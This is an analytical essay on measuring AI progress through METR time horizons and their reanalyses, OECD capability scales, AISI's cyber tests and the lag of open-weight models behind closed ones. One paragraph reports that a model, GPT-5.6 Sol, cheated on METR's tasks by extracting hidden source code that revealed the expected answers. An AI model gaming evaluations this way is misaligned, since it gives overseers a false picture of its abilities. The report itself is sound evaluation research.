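The seven-month doubling time reported in March 2025 was an average over six years, and o3 was already well above the trend line. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 0.6% probability of a gap that large arising by chance, and suggested that progress since 2024 might be faster than that average.

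In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The added long tasks made the estimates for the strongest models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its central estimate. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. On the old tasks, the move raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered the one for o3 from 94 to 78, so the software around a model and chance variation between runs both affect the result. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, at 56 minutes on the original setup, 59 on the new software and 60 with the new tasks.

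| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

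After Opus 4.6, METR began to run out of hard tasks. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest tasks, chosen to find the limit of the model's abilities quickly, but could not find that limit. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR thought the results fitted a roughly on-trend advance, but said it would need more hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

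When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. If newer models cheat more, a trend line will partly reflect how well evaluators detect cheating.

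METR's November 2026 update was meant to address the shortage of hard tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

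Faisal and Newsroom America both understate the change from the original chart by writing that it showed a doubling every four months, when it showed one every seven. It's also unclear whether progress sped up during 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two that METR published in January (131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024). The update looks more like a continuation of the faster recent trend on harder tasks.

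### Projecting a 40-hour week

Suppose someone in early 2025 wanted to know when AI agents would be able to do a week of human work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. A 40-hour week is about 41 times as long, so the time horizon would have to double about 5.3 times.

At seven months per doubling, that takes 37 months, until spring 2028. At four months it takes 21 months, until early December 2026, and at 3.6 months it takes 19, until about October 2026. METR's result for GPT-6 Astra agrees with the faster rates, but it is a weak test of the 3.6-month figure, which METR estimated partly from the same recent models. The rates METR published in January are a fairer check. The 131-day rate gives January 2027 and the 89-day rate gives June 2026, and the actual result came between those dates.

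Forecasters who stuck with the long-run average did worse. In April 2026, Understanding AI assumed that task length would double every six or seven months and expected AI agents to complete week-long tasks in 2027.

The projected date also depends on the starting point. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. At seven months per doubling, the low end gives October 2028 and the high end October 2027. At 3.6 months per doubling, the two dates are about six months apart. The doubling time matters more here, since changing it alone from seven months to 3.6 moves the date from spring 2028 to autumn 2026.

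These time horizons are for a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones but doubled at almost the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that agents can do a task 80% of the time two doublings after they can do it half the time, which was 14 months at the 2025 rate. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, the wait is only about seven months, and agents would do week-long tasks 80% of the time around the middle of 2027. METR does not try to measure 99% reliability because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

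Kwa and colleagues also extended their trend line to a working month of 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from a 40-hour week in late 2026, two more doublings at the current rate would reach a working month in about mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in their range. The forecast went wrong mainly because the doubling time shortened.

### How good the data are for long tasks

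METR estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time by seeing where it starts to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 solved so many of the tasks that a wide range of curves fit its results about equally well, so its interval is wide and the top is less certain than the bottom. Only 31 tasks of eight hours or more were available to narrow the estimate.

The lengths of those tasks are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time for 29% of its 228 tasks, for instance because too few people had completed them. The estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, where they matter most. METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 longest.

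With so little data on the longest tasks, results depend more on how the data is analysed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Fixing it cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. A 20% cut is small compared with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, but because the error mainly affected new models, it also made the trend look too steep.

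People who reuse the data have to decide how to handle the unreliable points. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule and leaves out models with time horizons above 16 hours. It then extends the trend to estimate when time horizons will reach a working week, month and year, with a range around each date. The paper states that the ranges reflect only which models are in the sample and leave out uncertainty about the tasks. The 16-hour rule also removes recent models because they scored high, which would tend to make the fitted growth too slow.

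### Two reanalyses

Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They fitted the curve's shape to the data and used the same curve for every AI model. Their fuller version draws on item-response theory, the statistics behind school and aptitude tests, which estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the same set of answers.

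They tested how well each method predicts by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the data and scoring it on the rest. A simpler method that METR had already tried, in which β is the same for every model, beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. The new version with the spline did better still.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model's time horizon can rise from 4 minutes to 15 without the model becoming much more capable. This affects the earlier part of METR's chart more than the recent part. Time horizons grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, crossing the flat stretch, so some of that growth reflects little gain in capability. Above half an hour, the curve is close to the straight line METR assumed. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their calculation doesn't use release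 dates, so the method didn't create the trend that appears when they plot their estimates by date.

ErnestScribbler criticized how METR handles human completion times. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, though it often rests on a few attempts, and ignores people who gave up or got the answer wrong. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around time horizons by 14%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who failed a task would presumably have needed longer than those who finished it.

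METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because its testers lack the background a regular employee would have. These two biases push in opposite directions, and I don't expect them to cancel exactly. Neither affects the doubling time much, as long as it is the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler describes one bias that might differ between them, but could not test for it without more data from METR. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, METR would underestimate newer models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

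### Does the trend hold outside the test?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, which most jobs lack. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They repeated the method on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, against 143 days on their own tasks over a similar period. The gap may be because the people who estimated the times for SWE-bench underestimated how long the easy problems take. Kwa and colleagues also scored their own tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy ones. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged all of an agent's work, not only whether the work passed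 automatic tests.

The gap may persist because developers improve their models with reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and maths. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

The November update tested this kind of work directly. In the evaluation-design exercise, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The bar is presumably somewhat lower than the standard METR would set for a test it wanted to use. Such a rating shows improvement but can't give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR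 expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised by the results.

METR made a similar distinction when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR (2026) called the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but thought, with some uncertainty, that it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

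The best data on real work come from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks that employees give them. In October the agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

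A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours on OpenAI's internal work. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, so the benchmark overstates the length of internal tasks an agent can do by roughly 15 to 20 times. The growth rates look much closer. If success falls with task length on OpenAI's tasks as it does on METR's, going from 23% to 46% takes a 3.4-fold increase in the time horizon, which over seven months is a doubling every four months. This rough calculation overstates growth if employees learned to give agents easier tasks during that time, and understates it if they started trusting agents with harder ones.

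Naam reads the internal data much more pessimistically, arguing that the gap between benchmark projections and real work is widening. He estimates that on September 1 the best models had an 80% time horizon (the length of tasks they complete with 80% success) of 26.7 hours on benchmark tasks. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

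An addendum to his article addresses three objections, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which he used to estimate the benchmark figure, may be the wrong measure. I think this objection weakens his 133-fold figure. If the usual ratio holds, METR's figure of about 40 hours at 50% would mean roughly 7 to 10 hours at 80%, or about a quarter to two-fifths of his estimate. That would be 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is still a very large gap and close to the 33 he gets when he compares the same models on both sides.

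Another objection is that some of the tasks employees hand over may be impossible, for example because the agent lacks access it needs. METR avoids most such cases because people have usually completed its tasks. Impossible tasks would lower the 80% figure far more than the 50% one. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length can't be done, no agent will ever reach 80%. There are signs of this in OpenAI's data, where the 80% horizon is around 11 times shorter than the 50% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks. Impossible tasks would also explain why the 80% figure grew slowly while success on longer tasks doubled. But employers face impossible tasks too, so Naam's number may be closer to the experience of using an agent, even if it understates what the agent can do.

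The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's assessment in early November found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but it can't settle Naam's question because Anthropic had METR redact the most informative evidence. Naam calls the redaction irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish internal data as detailed as OpenAI's.

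## Capability scales written for policymakers

METR's trend covers software and research work, but governments also have to plan for classrooms, hospitals and factories. Nobody has a series of timed tests for calming a rowdy class or helping a patient get dressed. A capability scale covers such work by describing ordered levels of ability, and AI is assigned to one of them based on expert judgment or test results.

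The OECD published the broadest set of capability scales for policymakers in June 2025. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* presents nine scales with five levels each, in a beta version that the OECD plans to revise after feedback. The OECD also runs PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, and its *From PISA to AI* describes the indicators as groundwork for "a PISA for AI".

### Nine domains, five levels

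Level 1 on each scale covers things AI has long been able to do, such as keyword search, and level 5 covers everything a person can do in that domain. Moving up a level means handling a different kind of task rather than scoring higher on the old kind. The table gives the November 2024 ratings, with OECD example tasks for the rated level and the one above it.

| Domain | Rating | Example at that level | Example one level up |
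|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Scoring essays | Dialogue that needs context and broad knowledge |
| Social interaction | 2 | Recognising individuals | Taking turns at a road junction |
| Problem solving | 2 | Science problems in the field's own terms | Science problems in everyday words |
| Creativity | 3 | Winning a video game with an unexpected strategy | A funny, personal wedding speech |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Doing the weekly shopping on a budget | Working out an unfamiliar door handle |
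| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Summarising information | Household chores |
| Vision | 3 | Recognising faces | Intricate quality control in a factory |
| Manipulation | 2 | Putting toy blocks in a container | Setting a table |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Picking fruit | Helping to assemble furniture |

These ratings are for the best AI system of any kind. The creativity rating belongs to AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, and the OECD puts language models a level lower. The problem-solving rating of 2 belongs to old-style symbolic programs, which follow explicit logical rules and beat people at narrow jobs such as logistics planning. *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1 for problem solving, so the rating of 2 does not describe ChatGPT.

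To earn a level, a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of that level's description. Under this rule, language models barely reached level 3 for language because they reasoned poorly, made things up and could not keep learning. The OECD describes a stricter rule in its methods chapter, which requires AI at a given level to simulate all aspects of the ability up to that level. Language models would probably have stayed at level 2 under the stricter rule.

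It means little that every rating is a 2 or a 3. The experts put past achievements at the lower levels and unsolved problems at the upper ones, so AI was bound to land near the middle, as the OECD acknowledges. A panel that wrote such scales in 2015 would probably have put the AI of 2015 in the middle too.

### The evidence behind the ratings

The project took five years. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report and another 25 reviewed them. The European Union helped pay for the report, which the OECD (2025) published alongside the indicators. The report includes a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, that the OECD left out of the beta release.

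The vision scale has some of the best evidence. The OECD's experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, picking ones that worked fairly reliably. Half performed at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The experts also rated 32 component skills using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's opinions. Both exercises suggested that level 3 is the highest level at which AI performs robustly.

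Language also has thousands of tests to draw on, but several other domains have much less evidence. The manipulation expert found 11 relevant benchmark tasks, but none that covered level 4 or 5 comprehensively. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark, so the experts relied on examples of what particular systems had produced. For robotic intelligence, they combined a literature review with workshops and interviews to reach a consensus. The OECD says experts estimated the higher levels even where they had no solid performance measures. Policymakers will most want to know when AI reaches those levels.

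The scales are also inconsistent in places. Metacognition, the ability to judge one's own reasoning, gets a 2 in the overview and "levels 2-3" in the detailed chapter. On the knowledge scale, language models stop making things up at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD says it may need to resolve these inconsistencies and warns that many researchers may not agree with its ratings.

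### Rating a current model on problem solving

The problem-solving scale shows how much the descriptions leave open to interpretation. The right-hand column below applies each level to an invented case, a hospital that keeps running out of beds.

| Level | Problems the AI can solve | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Structured problems in precise terms | Assign patients to beds under fixed rules |
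| 2 | Problems stated "using conventional domain abstractions" | Predict occupancy from a given model of admissions and discharges |
| 3 | "Problems described in everyday language" | Build that model from a manager's written account |
| 4 | "Everyday commonsense and some professional problems", which the AI identifies itself | Notice that discharges are running late and work out a remedy |
| 5 | "Complex, multidisciplinary problems" with a social side | Also settle the dispute between wards that causes the delay |

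In late 2024 the experts kept language models at level 1 because the models were too brittle, even though they could read problems in everyday language. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD paper that builds scenarios on the indicators, reports that AI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also cites a test of digital tasks from 44 occupations, in which expert graders rated the best AI's work at least as good as a professional's 47.6% of the time. By late 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish software tasks that take a person about a week.

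A rater who counts that software work as professional problem solving could argue for level 4. Another would reply that people chose and wrote up the problems in all these tests, whereas a level 4 system finds the problem itself. Level 4 systems also learn from past experience. A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, but the model can keep notes and read them later, and raters could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as learning.

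Raters could also disagree about reliability, since the OECD attaches no number to "consistently and reliably". METR's week-long figure is for a 50% success rate, and agents did much worse on OpenAI's internal work. A rater who requires a 90% success rate might not assign a level above 2.

Level 3 looks like the fairest rating, because current models can clearly solve hard problems stated in ordinary language and fail mostly on long or loosely specified work. Language models would then have risen two levels since 2024, but the published rating would rise by only one because symbolic programs had already reached level 2.

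### The UK's cyber ladder

AISI also uses levels, but it assigns them by testing which tasks a model can do. It sorts its cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in code, into four levels of human experience: novice, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, apprentice-level tasks are those for a person with less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years.

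AISI found that models completed 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. Two teams that ran the same tasks on the same model should get similar results, but two panels using the OECD's descriptions might not. Someone still has to judge how much experience a task demands.

A model can complete a task at one level and still fail many tasks at lower levels. The generation of models that completed its first expert-level task still failed half the apprentice-level ones, so "AI reaches expert level" would be a misleading headline. The UK government's press release correctly mentioned one expert-level task, but described it as requiring "up to 10 years of experience", when 10 years is the minimum for the top category.

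AISI also calculates time horizons from its cyber tests, using METR's method with expert estimates of how long each task would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a revised estimate, from February 2026, of a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI doesn't yet know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

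The ladder alone could not have produced those estimates. It has no rung above expert, so it will no longer measure progress once models complete most of the expert tasks. AISI has already added harder tests, which simulate attacks that require many steps in sequence. In spring 2026, it reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one from start to finish.

### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across the full range of mental abilities. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers. Its performance levels compare AI with people:

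| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

*Levels of AGI* classes a system as narrow if it does one kind of task and as general otherwise. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. They rated ChatGPT as general but only emerging, because it did most cognitive tasks less well than a competent adult. This describes the symbolic planners better than the OECD's scale, which gives a 2 to a program that plans deliveries better than any person. *Levels of AGI* would record both the program's skill and its narrowness.

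The OECD objects that definitions such as "outperforms 100% of humans" are abstract and hard to measure. The objection is fair, because placing a general system on the *Levels of AGI* scale would require comparable results from skilled adults on most kinds of mental work, and nobody has them. The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine of its own scales as a possible benchmark for AGI, but most of those top levels lack adequate tests too. *Levels of AGI* also leaves out physical work, so a system could qualify as AGI there while still at level 2 on the OECD's manipulation scale.

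### Ordered levels have no growth rate

The numbers 1 to 5 only rank the levels. Suppose AI takes two years to get from level 3 to level 4 in language and one year to get from level 4 to level 5. Progress may have sped up, or the second step may have been smaller. Researchers cannot calculate a doubling time from the levels, as they can from time horizons, because level 4 is not twice level 2 in the way that four hours is twice two hours.

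The OECD's own follow-up work has this problem. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in May 2026, compares the abilities an occupation requires with AI's abilities in each of the nine domains and combines the differences into an index. A low score means AI is close to what the job needs. *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports scores of 0.8 for office and administrative support, 5.8 for legal occupations and 6.4 for community and social service. These scores suggest that the OECD adds up differences in level, so that falling one level short in vision counts as much as falling one level short in social interaction.

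The difference between clerks and social workers is probably large enough to remain under any sensible spacing of the levels, but the difference between lawyers and social workers might not be. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD stresses that the index measures potential exposure and doesn't predict job losses.

Panels are also slow. The experts settled their ratings in November 2024, and the OECD published them seven months later, after more advanced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 had come out. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, but early that year its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version and asked members of a European Commission forum for evidence. In mid-2026 the OECD's project web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future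 of Skills*, showed the new exposure measure but no revised ratings. Meanwhile, METR's time horizon for the best models rose from about an hour in February 2025 to about 40 hours in late 2026.

Some of this delay is fixable. The OECD has announced a monthly survey of experts, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, and plans to start developing new tests in 2027. But even a monthly panel would often report no change, because a model can improve a great deal without reaching the next level.

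Systems with very different abilities can also get the same level. The OECD put GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o had a strong memory for social information but no body and no sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and basic perception but was much worse at social problem solving. The shared rating would not help a care home choose between them. The social interaction scale already has seven dimensions, from social memory to emotional skills, so the OECD could fix much of this by publishing a score for each.

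### Why plain descriptions are still useful

Timed software tasks leave out most of what people do at work, and for social and physical abilities a rough description may be all an official can get. Descriptions are also easier to use than benchmark scores. *From PISA to AI* gives the example of an OpenAI model that scored 0.893 on a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. An official can do more with a statement that robots can move blocks into a container but can't yet reliably set a table.

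The OECD also argues that human abilities change little, so a scale built on them will last while benchmarks go out of date. This is a good argument for keeping the descriptions, but the ratings still need to be updated.

Descriptions also let officials check a rating against their own field. A factory inspector can watch a robot arm and judge whether it copes with clutter. A good wedding speech is level 4 on the creativity scale, but the OECD rated language models at level 2, so anyone who has asked a chatbot for a wedding speech can see that the scale needs another look. Social interaction is harder to check this way because, as the OECD points out, people tend to believe that AI is responding to them socially even when it isn't.

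## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Time horizons and capability levels describe the best AI available, but governments also need to know how soon those capabilities will become widely available. Anyone can download open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu, and the developers can't monitor their use or withdraw them afterwards. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs only through its developer's service. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. Officials use it to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability spreads, and to judge whether US controls on chip exports are slowing China's AI development.

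### Calculating the lag

For a score s on a given test:

lag at s = release date of the first open-weight model to reach s − release date of the first closed model to reach s

In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, for example, the closed models o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score 147.3, 150.0 and 153.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 score 148.2 and 151.6.

| Score | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
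|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | o3, April 16, 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 27, 2026 | 286 days |
| 148 | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 27, 2026 | 173 days |
| 149 | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 20, 2026 | 256 days |
| 151 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 20, 2026 | 153 days |

The lag ranges from five months to more than nine, and a one-point change in the score can shift it by three or four months. The scores are not precise to one point. For example, Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.5 runs from 145 to 155.

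Some lags are also unfinished. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 155 points on February 5, 2026, and no open-weight model had done so by May 28, so the lag at 155 was then at least 112 days. Because an average of completed lags would leave such cases out, analysts usually take the best open-weight model on a given day and ask how long ago a closed model first reached its score. This lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3.

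The measured lag also depends on how strictly catching up is defined. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark scores many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. By that rule, the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. If the open-weight model's central estimate must exceed the closed model's, the lag is six months. The gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, which is about seven months of progress at the index's recent growth of 14 points a year. Six months is the better figure for most policy purposes, since "caught up" normally means equal or better.

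Measuring the lag from public release makes it look too short, because companies have models before they release them. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, nearly four months before releasing it. If measured from the announcement, the lag at 147 points would be 403 days instead of 286. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected users in April 2026, so a measure that counts only public models would start the lag at a later date. Nobody outside the companies knows how large this error is.

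### The indices and their biases

Early comparisons used single benchmarks. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 beat the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on hard science questions and 29 on maths problems. Gaps in percentage points vary from test to test and don't translate into months of lag, so analysts moved to composite indices.

Two indexes are in common use. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs the same set of tests on each model itself and averages the results in its Intelligence Index. It updates the set as models improve, so scores from different versions are hard to compare. Raschka instead used the company's Progress Index, which is meant for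 comparisons over time.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* applies one version of the Intelligence Index to every model since 2023. The early models score so low on the current tests that their order is mostly noise, and the analysis leaves out one small model because the index ranked it above clearly stronger ones. SemiAnalysis instead splits the history into eras and looks at the benchmarks that mattered in each.

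The measured lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, depended heavily on the test. On the Progress Index, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that it trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index. If Fable 5, released in early June, was the first closed model above it, the lag on that index was about seven weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat both models at front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, so it had no lag on that test. Official tests soon found that it did far worse at writing cyber exploits.

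Training to the benchmark probably makes open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares eight private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, with nine public ones. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate of the gap may be too low for this reason. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading US ones, and notes that open-weight models are very far behind on a few unusual tests such as ARC-AGI-2. He still considers open-weight models strong, and calls it naive to attribute their success to overfitting.

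A model distilled from a stronger one improves most on the kinds of question its developer put to the stronger model, so it can match that model on an index and still fall well short elsewhere. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber results. A lab that depends on distillation can follow closely but will struggle to overtake the leaders, because it needs a better model to copy. A short lag is therefore a poor guide to what the lab could do on its own.

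### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI's first study of the question, in November 2024, estimated the lag at about a year, and its October 2025 study estimated it at three months. Much of the difference must come from method rather than from a real narrowing of the gap, because the later figure is an average that goes back to January 2023, so the two studies cover many of the same models. The 2024 study compared models on individual benchmarks and on training compute, while the 2025 study used the composite index. Raschka's figures support this explanation, since they put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open-weight model of mid-2024, only 71 days behind.

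In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of 4.4 months by fitting trends to METR's time horizons. In that fit, closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months, so at any moment they can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)).

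Estimates of the lag in cyber capabilities are longer than estimates of the general lag from the same period. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index in October and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

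| Source | Date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | November 2024 | Single benchmarks and training compute | about 1 year |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| AISI | December 2025 | General capability | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, average for 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Its own cyber tests | 4–7 months |
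| Mozilla | September 2026 | METR time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 6 months (Amazon's Ergo) |

A trend is hard to see in this table because nearly every row uses a different method. Where the method stayed the same, the lag grew from three months to four on Epoch AI's general index and shrank on AISI's cyber tests. In Interconnects, Lambert takes the view that the gap is holding steady at about six months.

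Extrapolating the lag has already failed once. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the shrinking gap on the Intelligence Index to predict the day an open-weight model would reach the frontier, but on that day the best one was three months behind. The same mistake would be easy to make with Mozilla's figures. Mozilla finds that open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months, and if its growth rates for open and closed models both held, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

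### Official tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs its own tests on Chinese models. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was worse at cyber and software engineering tasks than GPT-5 and Opus 4, an Anthropic model more than five months older. But Kimi K2 Thinking scores higher than Opus 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by 145.6 to 143.4. The difference is within the margin of error, but it fits the suspicion that indices overstate how well open-weight models do practical work.

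The following year, CAISI judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. UK AISI and CAISI reached a similar verdict on Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build a working attack from a known software weakness. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. Two months later, CAISI named GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

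These verdicts rank models but mostly don't give a lag in months. AISI's July study does. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

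A lag in scores also does not reflect differences in price. AISI estimates that one attempt at the network attack cost $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

### The lag as time to prepare

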